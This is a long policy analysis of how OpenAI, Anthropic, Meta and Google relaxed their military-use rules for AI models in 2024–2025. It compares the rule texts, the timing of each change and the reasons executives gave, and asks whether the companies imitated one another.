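The November 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon made Claude available inside Palantir's data-analysis platform. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* lists the intended tasks, which included reviewing documents, finding patterns, and helping officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations". The officials would keep their authority to decide. Palantir's system was accredited at Impact Level 6, which the Pentagon requires for secret data, so defence agencies could use Claude on classified material.

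The deal changed access much more than it changed the rules. Most of the planned tasks needed no exception, because Anthropic's general policy did not prohibit defence agencies from reviewing documents or looking for patterns in data. Agencies could analyse foreign intelligence under the June exceptions, which seem to have stayed the same. Help with urgent decisions is the hardest task to classify. An officer with a few minutes to decide where to send troops is doing something close to battlefield management, and the companies did not explain where permitted help would end.

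Wider access can also make an unchanged rule harder to enforce. Anthropic relies on its own staff to detect violations and to limit or close accounts. This is easier on an ordinary account than on a classified network that another company runs. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that its view of how agencies use its models "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a much longer and more specific section on weapons. It forbids software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and fitting weapons to drones, and it still lists battlefield management among the prohibited kinds of tracking. OpenAI's drone-defence work with Anduril could easily break these rules, unless Anthropic agreed to an exception for a government customer. The policy also states, as the 2024 version did not, that it does not "categorically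 prohibit use by any particular industry", which rules out the blanket ban that some accounts attribute to the company.

### Meta

Meta had the broadest military ban of the four companies. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, published with the model in July 2023, prohibits activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", including any use related to a list of fields that begins with "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same item covers everything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for military goods and technical data. Because the policy covers any use "related to" these fields, a customer would have struggled to argue that it allowed harmless military work.

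Meta's military clause for Llama 2 resembles OpenAI's old ban. Both companies put military work under a heading about physical harm, with weapons development nearby, and OpenAI's heading had been public for five months when Llama 2 came out. Meta's lawyers may have borrowed from OpenAI, or lawyers at both companies may have started from similar lists of dangerous activities. Meta didn't drop its clause when OpenAI dropped its ban. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3, released in April 2024, still had the clause, as did the one for Llama 3.2 that September.

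In November 2024 Meta kept the clause but exempted certain customers. It approved more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Clegg named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners and described some of their projects. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. The general policy could have prohibited even this maintenance work, because ITAR covers a lot of technical data about military aircraft. Scale AI, which adapts models for government customers, was training Llama for plainly military tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

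Meta defined its exception by customer, whereas Anthropic had defined its own by both customer and use. Clegg wrote that countries have a responsibility to use AI ethically and in line with international law, but he did not list any uses that remained off limits to the exempted customers. The policy's separate weapons clause would not have restrained them much, because it covers "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)", and an army's missiles are neither guns nor illegal. The general prohibition on activities that risk death or injury might cover missiles, but read literally it would also forbid much of what an army does. Meta almost certainly did not intend to enforce it against customers it had just invited to plan military operations.

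Meta soon extended the exception beyond the United States. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, citing Bloomberg, reported similar access for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Meta confirmed this the following September. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced that the company was also adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government", so by then its licensing depended partly on American foreign policy.

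Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* from 2025 repeats the military clause, with references to two American laws on biological and chemical weapons, but does not mention the exception. Someone who read only the policy would conclude that the US Army may not use Llama.

### An exception for a model that anyone can download

Anthropic's exceptions give agencies extra permissions on a service that Anthropic or its partners run. Llama's weights are already on the internet, so Meta's exception works entirely through the licence. Anyone who uses Llama accepts Meta's licence agreement, and a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* makes the acceptable use policy part of that agreement. A contractor that used Llama for military work without permission would therefore breach the licence, and Meta could sue. The exception in effect assures approved customers that Meta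 will not sue them for that work.

This gives Meta very little control once it has granted an exception. Kaplan says it is an advantage that governments can train Llama further on their own secret data, run it on classified systems and install it on devices in the field. But if Meta objected to what they did, it could only withdraw its permission, because unlike Anthropic it could not switch the model off.

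The general ban was just as hard to enforce against people who ignored it. The Chinese military adaptation of Llama was a chatbot called ChatBIT, built from Llama 2. Some of the researchers who built it had ties to the People's Liberation Army, according to GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. The researchers wrote that they had optimised it for "question-answering tasks in the military field". heise online's *Meta’s Llama is used for military purposes* described it as a tool for analysing military data and making operational decisions, though not a particularly powerful one.

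Meta could also have tried to train the model to refuse military requests. Klyman found that the risks Meta tried to reduce through Llama 2's training closely matched its acceptable use policy. The examples he quotes include terrorism, human trafficking and bad medical advice, but not military work. The military clause was probably a legal restriction that the model's training did little to enforce. Even if Meta had trained the model to refuse, anyone with the weights could have reversed that training.

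### Google

Google's 2018 pledge concerned what Google itself would "design or deploy", and it qualified each of the four "applications we will not pursue". The weapons item, for instance, covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. Google also said it would look for more work with the military in other areas, including recruitment and search and rescue.

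The pledge therefore still allowed many military uses. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of Gemini, Google's family of language models, so Google could arguably have sold it to the Pentagon without breaking the pledge. Helping to design or deploy a targeting system built on Gemini would have been a problem, but it is less clear that Google would have been responsible for one that a customer built alone. The 2018 principles took account of this difference, since Google was supposed to consider, when assessing a use, whether it was providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or developing something custom.

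By 2024, Google's *AI Principles* said "this list may evolve" after the four applications that Google would not pursue. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The new version has three headings, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and does not name any application that Google will refuse to pursue. The closest replacement is a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google intends these to keep its work in line with what users want, its responsibilities to society and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

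The phrase about international law comes from Google's 2018 pledge, where it defined a category of technology that Google would not build. In 2025 it became one of several aims for Google's review procedures, listed after users' goals. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because Google also promised in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that its research and applications would "stay consistent with" the same principles of law.

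Even so, a promise to follow international law is no substitute for a promise not to build weapons. International law bans some weapons and restricts how armies may use the rest, but it does not stop a country from having missiles or armed drones, so Google could build many of the things its old pledge ruled out and still respect the law. The ban on illegal uses in its product terms does not prevent this either, because such weapons can be legal.

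Google added a note above the 2018 post saying it had "made updates" to its principles, but did not draw attention to what it had removed. Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) that the blog post accompanying the change did not mention the deleted commitments. They asked whether Google was developing anything that could count as a weapon.

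The deletion probably mattered less for sales of ordinary cloud services and language models than for custom weapons work, which the old pledge had most clearly excluded. Google still turns down some weapons work. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", but it had already withdrawn from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But Google's principles no longer require it to refuse such work, so its managers could choose to accept it in future.

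### Whether the four companies made the same change

The table covers each company's main change and, for Meta, the extension to allied countries.

| Company | Instrument | Barred before | Became allowed | Stayed barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy, with a ban deleted | Weapons development; "military and warfare" | Military work that does not involve weapons or harm | Developing or using weapons; injuring people; destroying property |
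| Anthropic | Contract exceptions to a usage policy | Making weapons; tracking people without consent, including battlefield management | Foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies | Designing or using weapons; disinformation; censorship; malicious cyber operations |
| Meta | Exception to an open-model licence | Military, warfare, espionage and ITAR-controlled work; guns and illegal weapons | National security work by US agencies and contractors, later also by nine allied countries, NATO and EU institutions | Military work by everyone else; guns and illegal weapons |
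| Google | Statement of principles, with a pledge deleted | Technologies for injuring people; surveillance that violates accepted norms; two broader categories of harm | Weapons and surveillance work that Google judges lawful and worth the risk | No listed application; only general commitments on oversight and international law |

OpenAI and Google removed different restrictions. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use but kept its rule against weapons. Google, which had never published a general military ban, dropped its rule against weapons. Its principles had allowed most non-weapons military work since 2018, so it did not need to change them to match OpenAI's policy. If Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, it was more likely responding to OpenAI's military work, such as the drone-defence work with Anduril, than to the change in OpenAI's policy.

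Meta's change differed from OpenAI's for a practical reason. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers or through partners, so after deleting its ban it could still refuse to serve any army. If Meta had deleted the military clause from Llama's licence, it would have given permission to every army in the world, including China's. An exception for named countries was the only way to let the Pentagon use Llama without letting every other army use it too. Meta would have faced this problem whether it was copying OpenAI or answering a request from the US government, so the exception is not evidence for either explanation.

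Anthropic changed its written rules the least of the four companies. It relaxed one set of restrictions for one kind of work, and its rule against weapons continued to apply. After February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic still prohibited customers from developing weapons, Meta's restrictions depended on the customer's nationality, and Google no longer had an explicit pledge on the subject. If each company had simply lowered its standards to those of its least restrictive rival, their rules should have become more alike.

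All four changes removed obstacles to work for American defence or intelligence agencies. One would expect this whether the agencies had asked each company separately or the companies had been competing for the agencies' business. The texts suggest that the companies did not copy each other's rules, but a company could still have copied a rival's decision to work with the military and written its own terms.

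An executive deciding whether to follow a rival may also have been reacting to headlines rather than the policies themselves. By early 2025, someone who relied on press accounts could have believed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all abandoned military bans, when only OpenAI had deleted one. That mistaken belief could have made it easier for Google to give up its own pledge.

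## The order and timing of the changes

The five events spanned 391 days, with gaps of 299, 3, 27 and 62 days between them. At first glance this looks like the chain reaction in the threshold model. OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, the others kept their restrictions for almost ten months, and then three more changes followed Meta's announcement within 92 days.

That impression holds only without the exceptions for intelligence agencies that Anthropic announced in June 2024 in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The usage policy allowing them took effect on 6 June, 148 days after OpenAI's change and 151 days before Meta's. Anthropic could not have been following Meta's public example, and its November deal with Palantir added to a government business it already had. The exceptions came six months before OpenAI's deal with Anduril, so OpenAI could have been following Anthropic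 by then.

OpenAI's technology was also moving into government during the quiet months. In May, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, put a version of GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud for intelligence agencies. In August, Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services centred on GPT-4 on classified systems, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). With these events included, the sequence looks more like a gradual series of steps that sped up in November. Either growing demand or developers slowly copying one another could have produced this pattern.

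### How long a military deal takes

Lead times could show which deals began before a rival's announcement, but companies seldom disclose when they started work.

Microsoft is an exception. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the company spent 18 months working on its top-secret system, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the system after it went live. If the 18 months ended in May 2024, Microsoft began this work about fourteen months before OpenAI dropped its military ban.

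Eighteen months is probably longer than a typical deal takes, because Microsoft was building the first system of its kind. A developer can save much of that time by using a partner's accredited system, as Anthropic did with Palantir's. Palantir's commercial customers were already using Claude on its platform, according to the companies' joint press release. OpenAI was further behind on security approvals. In November 2024, ten months after its policy change, it was still seeking a standard federal authorisation for cloud services, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI further expands its generative AI work with the federal government*.

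The timing of negotiations is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its suit against the Pentagon, dates the company's work on government partnerships and approvals to 2023 and says Anthropic's position "did not happen overnight". Anthropic had a reason to choose an early date, because it wanted the court to see it as a long-standing and loyal supplier. The complaint also describes talks about a Pentagon AI platform that began in the fall of 2025 and led to a dispute still unresolved in late February 2026. Most negotiations are presumably quicker because they are less bitter.

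OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon suggests that a company close to a deal can choose when to complete and announce it. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff one Friday afternoon that a potential agreement was emerging, and announced the agreement that evening. The government broke with Anthropic the same day. Although the deal seemed to come together in hours, talks must have begun before Altman mentioned them to staff, and OpenAI had held a separate Pentagon agreement since 2025.

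### Anthropic, three days after Meta

Meta made its announcement on a Monday and Anthropic followed on the Thursday. If Anthropic had been responding to Meta, it would have had three days to agree terms with Palantir and Amazon, get Claude running in Palantir's secret-level environment and clear a joint press release with both partners. That is very hard to believe, even with the accreditation already in place. Claude may also have been running on Palantir's platform before Meta's announcement, since according to the release it had become available there "earlier this month".

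Anthropic could have learned of Meta's plans in advance from Palantir or Amazon, which were among the 14 partners Clegg named on Monday and were also Anthropic's partners in its Thursday announcement. Either company could also have encouraged Anthropic to announce in the same week. There is no evidence that either did so, and a few days' warning would have affected only the date of Anthropic's announcement.

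Anthropic may more plausibly have been responding to the August deal between Microsoft and Palantir, which brought an OpenAI model to Palantir's government customers about three months before Claude reached them. Three months might have been long enough to respond, given how much of the technical work Palantir had already done. Lists of the four companies' changes usually omit the deal because Microsoft, not OpenAI, made it.

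### When Meta decided

Meta's announcement came well after at least some of the work it described. On the same day, Scale AI demonstrated Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for military planning and intelligence work. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale AI had adapted the model "over the last year", and some users in the military's combatant commands already had access to it on classified networks. Llama 3 had been out for less than seven months, so Scale AI must have begun with an older model or been imprecise about the timing. Either way, the work took much longer than a few days. Scale AI's engineers trained the model on military doctrine and international humanitarian law, and had to overcome its tendency to refuse questions about warfare.

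Llama's acceptable use policy prohibited this work unless Meta had given permission. Scale AI is unlikely to have ignored the licence, because Meta was one of its investors. More probably, Meta had approved the project privately, months before announcing a general exception. Lockheed Martin (2024) had also built Llama into one of its tools by the day of the announcement. On an earnings call on 30 October, Meta (2024) told investors that it was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government".

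Meta was interested in government customers even earlier. In March, Meta (2024) told the US Commerce Department that federal agencies were building tools on Llama 2, although it said the tools were for efficiency and better public services.

Meta and Anthropic may not have made their decisions in the order they announced them. Scale AI could have started working with Llama 3 as early as April 2024, so Meta may have approved military work before Anthropic published its exceptions in June. If so, neither company's public announcement prompted the other's decision. OpenAI's change in January came early enough to have influenced both decisions.

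### OpenAI and Anduril

OpenAI's deal with Anduril came 27 days after Anthropic's deal with Palantir, and it could more plausibly have been a reaction because OpenAI and Anduril had not yet built much. Anduril wrote in a statement, quoted by the defence reporter Albon, that the companies "will explore" how AI models could help against drones. They did not disclose any funding. Two companies could reach an agreement like that in a month.

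But OpenAI had decided to seek defence work before November. In mid-October, Lazzaro reported that the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that sells technology to government, to try to win Pentagon business. It had also hired Palantir's former head of information security. By early November, according to FedScoop, it had hired a former acting undersecretary of defense to lead its national security policy team. On 4 November, the day of Meta's announcement, OpenAI announced a limited deal to provide ChatGPT for administrative work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. That deal could not have been a reaction to Meta's announcement or to Anthropic's.

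Anthropic's deal with Palantir may have influenced OpenAI's defence work, though it did not bring OpenAI into the defence market. OpenAI's Air Force agreement covered paperwork and basic coding, while its partnership with Anduril put its models into air defence. Competition could have encouraged that step, because Anduril was also one of Meta's named partners for Llama and OpenAI might have worried about losing a customer to Meta. It is equally plausible that Anduril wanted several AI suppliers and approached OpenAI. Albon notes that the Pentagon was then pushing for counter-drone technology through the second phase of its Replicator programme. That would have given Anduril a reason to look for help regardless of Anthropic's deal.

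### Google

The timing of Google's change is very weak evidence of when the company decided to make it. Removing a pledge from a web page requires no accreditation, integration or outside partner, so Google could have done it within days of any rival's move. It could also have decided months earlier and waited. Google published the new principles on the same day as a revised version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which suggests some planning, but perhaps only a few weeks of it.

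By the time Google changed its policy, it had more examples to follow than any other developer. All three rivals had started or expanded military work, and two months had passed since the Anduril announcement, enough time to see how OpenAI's staff and the public reacted. This timing is consistent with Google cautiously imitating its rivals, but also with it waiting for a new president.

### Outside triggers

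On 1 November 2024, three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built from Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) drew on a paper from June and also described a separate paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. The story was awkward for Meta and soon drew attention in Congress, where the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited it as a reason for export controls.

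Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought it unlikely that Meta opened Llama to the Pentagon to repair the damage from the Reuters report, because it could not have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days. The existence of Defense Llama supports his view. Meta did know about the report before it appeared, since Reuters had interviewed its director of public policy, and it might have brought forward an announcement that was nearly ready. The report could therefore explain why Meta made the announcement on 4 November, but not why it had decided to allow military work. It has no obvious bearing on the other three companies' timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not offering the government models that anyone could download, and Google's pledge concerned its own work.

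The presidential election of 5 November explains less than its timing suggests. Meta made its announcement the day before the vote. Anthropic made its own two days after the vote, but the work behind it was already complete. OpenAI and Anduril had 29 days to take the result into account. Techyes (2024) pointed out that their deal could bring OpenAI political influence, because Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey was an early supporter of Donald Trump. That could have made Anduril a more attractive partner after the election, but it cannot explain why OpenAI was already seeking Pentagon work in October.

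Google's timing fits the change of administration better than any other company's. It removed its pledge 15 days after Trump's inauguration and 12 days after he signed an executive order on AI. The other companies made their main changes before he took office, so the new administration could have affected those changes only if the companies anticipated it. Any company that acted before the election would have been guessing who would win.

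The best candidate for a shared trigger in November is the national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October, which urged agencies to adopt AI. OpenAI referred to it when explaining the Air Force deal, and Scale AI's head of federal delivery mentioned it to DefenseScoop. The memorandum was too recent to have started either project, but OpenAI told FedScoop that it had explored work with agencies "in anticipation of" the memorandum, so the prospect of a directive could have influenced companies well before its publication. The memorandum might explain why OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all had government news in the same week. It is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI changed its policy in January or why Google waited until the following February.

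### Press accounts of one company following another

News reports often mentioned one company's move alongside its rivals' earlier ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) covered Anthropic's deal alongside Meta's announcement and reports that OpenAI was looking for defence customers. Albon wrote that the Anduril partnership continued "a recent trend". Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) called the partnership part of a "sea change" since Google left Project Maven. A 2025 NYU Stern headline described Google as joining other tech giants in a retreat.

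Such phrases can suggest to readers that the companies were copying one another, although the reporters generally did not go that far. None of these reports quoted an executive, an internal document or a Pentagon official to show that one company had acted because of another. Their evidence was the order of the events and the short time between them. Axios came nearer to a reason for imitation when it observed that companies already familiar with government contracting had an advantage, which would give latecomers a motive to hurry. It did not report that Anthropic or any other company had done so for that reason. Meyer, unusually, asked whether a company had had enough time to react, and concluded that it had not.

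### Where the timing leaves room for imitation

The table compares each move with the earlier moves that might have inspired it.

| Later move | Possible model | Gap | Room for imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exceptions | OpenAI's policy change | About 5 months | Some, though Anthropic dates its government work to 2023 |
| Meta's exception | OpenAI's policy change | 299 days | Plenty, even if Meta decided months before its announcement |
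| Meta's exception | Anthropic's exceptions | About 5 months | Some, unless Meta had already approved Scale AI's work |
| Anthropic's Palantir deal | Meta's exception | 3 days | Almost none |
| Anthropic's Palantir deal | Microsoft's deal with Palantir | About 3 months | Some |
| OpenAI's Anduril deal | Anthropic's Palantir deal | 27 days | Little for entering defence; some for this particular deal |
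| Google's deletion | Any of the earlier moves | 62 days or more | Plenty |

Meta and Anthropic made their announcements closer together than any other pair, but imitation is least plausible between those two. OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024, early enough to have influenced every later decision, but the timing alone cannot show that it did.

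## The reasons the companies gave

When executives at the four companies announced or defended these changes in 2024 and 2025, they talked about clearer rules, useful government work, democracy, China and the spread of capable models. None of them gave a competitor's looser military rule as a reason.

The companies' silence about imitation is only weak evidence against it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company copied others, and that it would admit this one time in twenty if it had and never if it hadn't. If the company stays silent, the chance that it copied falls only to about 49%.

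The companies' silence about their rivals is stronger evidence against the idea that they copied them to avoid blame, because a company can deflect blame this way only by mentioning the rivals that moved first. Google could have pointed to three rivals by February 2025 but did not. AI companies do name each other when the comparison makes them look good. In 2026, for example, OpenAI claimed that its new Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

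### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI first explained its January 2024 change as a matter of wording. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", partly because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He wrote that a principle like "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. This might explain why OpenAI shortened a long page, but not why it dropped the phrase "military and warfare", which was already short and easy to understand.

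Felix gave a second explanation in a later email: OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and the new policy was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, gave the same explanation at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people had thought it ruled out projects that OpenAI approved of. She also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

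The second explanation is easier to believe because it was slightly embarrassing, and a company inventing a reason would probably have chosen one that wasn't. When The Washington Times (2024) asked whether the DARPA work had broken OpenAI's rules, the company conceded that the old policy had left this unclear. DARPA had announced the project, a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in 2023, while the ban was still in force. OpenAI was therefore admitting that it might have violated its own policy by helping the military.

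DARPA's contest also gave OpenAI a reason to change its rules regardless of what its rivals' rules were. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the contest. Google's pledge left room for cybersecurity work with the armed forces, and Anthropic does not seem to have had a general military ban, so the project created a problem for OpenAI but not for them, which could have led OpenAI to change its rules first.

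The contest explains only part of the change. OpenAI could have kept the ban and made an exception for cyber defence, much as Anthropic did for foreign intelligence analysis five months later. OpenAI asked for "the ability to have these discussions", which suggests that it also wanted room for projects it had not yet agreed to.

### What governments needed

Anthropic justified its June 2024 exceptions almost entirely by its customers' needs. It wrote that it was adapting its service agreements to governments' "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities", and it hoped that AI would help elected governments serve the public. It did not mention China or any competitor. In keeping with its reputation as a safety-minded company, it also argued that the world could not make a safe transition to more powerful AI unless developers worked with governments. As an example, it cited giving the UK's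 AI Safety Institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a good argument for letting government experts test a model, but a weaker one for selling the model to intelligence agencies, which want to use it rather than inspect it.

Anthropic and Palantir promoted their November deal with an ordinary sales pitch. In their press release, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, Kate Earle Jensen, promised faster analysis of complex data and more efficient operations. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Jensen also said Anthropic was proud to be "at the forefront" of bringing responsible AI to classified environments. She evidently thought that being early would impress customers, which suggests that Anthropic was competing, though not that it was responding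 to any particular rival.

The other three companies also cited government needs. In its October 2024 statement, OpenAI suggested using its models for logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Clegg mentioned tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defences, and Google wrote of AI that "supports national security". These reasons may be sincere, but government agencies could also have used better software in 2023, when OpenAI and Meta still had their bans. Government needs can therefore explain the changes only if demand had grown or the models had become good enough to meet it.

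### Democracies and China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious argument than the one in his company's June announcement. In an essay published in October 2024, a month before the Palantir deal, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and use it partly for military superiority. He called this strategy the "entente". He also discussed US-China competition with ChinaTalk, mostly in connection with export controls.

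In 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei linked this argument directly to the company's defence work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had "worked proactively" to supply the military because he believed in using AI to defend democracies. The October essay suggests he already thought so in 2024, but he had more reason to stress it in 2026, when he needed to show that his company was not hostile to the armed forces.

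Clegg was the only one of these executives to name China as a competitor when announcing a change. His argument was mainly about technical standards. He expected the world to settle on a common open-source standard for AI "whether the United States engages or not", and thought an American standard would be better for democracies than a Chinese one. This is a reason to support American open models in general, but it bears only indirectly on whether the US Army should be allowed to use them.

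Clegg had also made much the same argument in March 2024, before Meta announced its exception. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024), he warned against restricting the release of AI models: "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others". Llama's acceptable use policy still prohibited military work at the time. If Meta could believe this and keep its ban, the belief alone does not explain why it made an exception in November.

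A threat to open models may explain more about Meta's exception. After Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul, urged Congress to pass the ENFORCE Act. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) warned that this bill could effectively prohibit American developers from releasing model weights. Meta therefore had good reason to show Washington that open models also helped American forces. Clegg's post did not mention the Reuters report. Meyer, writing in Fortune (2024), thought the post was perhaps mainly an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Meta had probably approved some military work months earlier, so the threat better explains how Clegg argued for the exception than why Meta first allowed such work.

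OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the Anduril partnership as protection for American troops. In the press release carried by ASDNews, he also said that OpenAI supported US-led efforts to make sure the technology "upholds democratic values", and that the partnership would help national security officials use AI responsibly.

### Google's similar wording

Google's argument about democracy closely resembled one that OpenAI had already published. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that democracies should stay ahead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". In February 2025, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis wrote in the company's blog post that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". In both texts, the next sentence was about what those who share these values should do, and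 it mentioned protecting people.

The two companies may have drawn on the same official language. OpenAI was responding to President Biden's national security memorandum, and both were writing partly for American officials, who often talk about democratic values. But Google's list differs from OpenAI's in only one of the three values and follows the same order, so it seems a little more likely that Google's writers had seen OpenAI's statement.

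Even if Google borrowed the sentence from OpenAI, it could have done so after deciding to drop its pledge. People who have to justify a decision often look at how others justified a similar one. The resemblance suggests that Google was paying attention to OpenAI's defence work, as it would have to in order to imitate it, but not that this work led it to drop the pledge.

### The argument that others will supply it anyway

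Hassabis came closer than any other executive to citing what rivals were doing. About a week after Google removed its pledge, he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*) that "there are tons of models available now", including Chinese, Western, open-source and proprietary ones, and that much of the technology had become a commodity. In April he told Perrigo that open models such as Llama and those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek were "pretty good", though the best proprietary models were better. He said that once a model was open source, the whole world could use it for anything.

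He did not explain exactly why this justified dropping the pledge. He may have meant that refusing to supply a technology does little good if the customer can get it elsewhere. Let H be the harm a customer would do with a company's model, and let s be the chance that the customer would find an equally good model if the company refused. The harm that the company can expect to prevent by refusing is:

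(1 − s)H

If H is 10, refusing prevents 8 units of harm when s is 0.2 but only 1 when s is 0.9. The company loses the contract either way, so its restriction becomes harder to justify as substitutes spread.

Whether this is common pressure or imitation depends on why s rose. If a Chinese laboratory releases a good model, every American developer's restriction may prevent less harm, whatever the others do, so the pressure is common to all of them. If s rises because OpenAI and Meta have agreed to serve the Pentagon, then Google is responding to its rivals' decisions, and its own change is at least partly imitation.

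Hassabis's examples support both readings, since DeepSeek is outside the group of four companies and Llama comes from Meta, which is in it. But he was talking about the release of models, not the rules attached to them. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with a military ban, and people willing to ignore the licence could still use the model for military work. Taken literally, his argument would have given Google a reason to drop its pledge even if Meta had never made an exception to its ban.

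The argument depends more on what rival companies allow when the customer is the Pentagon. American defence contractors had reason to obey Llama's licence, and the Pentagon was very unlikely to build its systems on a Chinese model. Its best alternatives to Google's models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI and Meta had both prohibited military use until 2024, so the Pentagon had more alternatives by 2025 partly because Google's rivals had loosened their restrictions.

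DeepSeek's models suggest that American forces could fall behind if companies like Google refuse the Pentagon, though they do not make refusing pointless. Hassabis seems to have had this risk in mind too, since he told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited".

That duty fits awkwardly with the claim that the technology is a commodity, because Google's refusal matters much more when it is uniquely suited to a job than when anyone can supply the model. Hassabis dealt with this by separating commodity technology from "bespoke" work, and Google wrote in its blog post that it would consider the same distinction when assessing projects. He told Perrigo that Google planned to focus its bespoke work on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it was the best in the world.

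Google could have worked on cyber defence, and arguably supplied general-purpose models, without removing its weapons pledge. The pledge mainly ruled out custom weapons, for which the Pentagon would have fewer substitutes. Hassabis did not argue that Google should build such weapons. He told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but added that "some countries are building them".

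Clegg and OpenAI's executives made related arguments about different competitors. Clegg worried that foreign developers would set the standard for open models. When employees objected to the Anduril deal, OpenAI's executives answered that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless, so democratic governments needed access to advanced technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. Neither argument depended on what other American companies were doing, whereas Hassabis's list of available models included some from those companies.

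If each company agrees because it expects its rivals to supply the technology, that expectation can come true. Suppose again that H is 10, that the contract is worth 5 units, and that s starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 for each rival that supplies the Pentagon. By refusing, a company prevents 10 units of harm if no rival supplies the Pentagon and 7 if one does, so it refuses in both cases. If two rivals do, refusing prevents only 4 units, which is less than the contract is worth, so it agrees. All four companies could therefore keep refusing or all keep agreeing, because in either case none would gain by switching alone. If all four agree, each can truthfully say that the others would supply the technology anyway, even though all four might have kept their restrictions if they had trusted one another.

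The argument also works only if preventing harm is the sole reason to keep a restriction, but Google's 2018 pledge was largely a promise about its own conduct.

### Admissions and evasions

Hassabis also gave Perrigo a commercial reason, saying that working with governments "allows us to work with other regulated important industries too ...". He did not explain the connection, but a supplier that can meet a government's security requirements should find it easier to reassure a bank. The commercial reason is more credible than most of the companies' appeals to principle, because it weakened his moral case and he had no need to mention it. It could have motivated Google even if its rivals were not seeking government work.

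Google said much less about the pledge itself. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the blog post that had left the pledge out (*Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025). In the letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), the senators first asked for the company's rationale, especially for dropping the limit on weapons. Manyika and Hassabis had explained why Google was updating its principles in general, but not why it no longer needed that limit.

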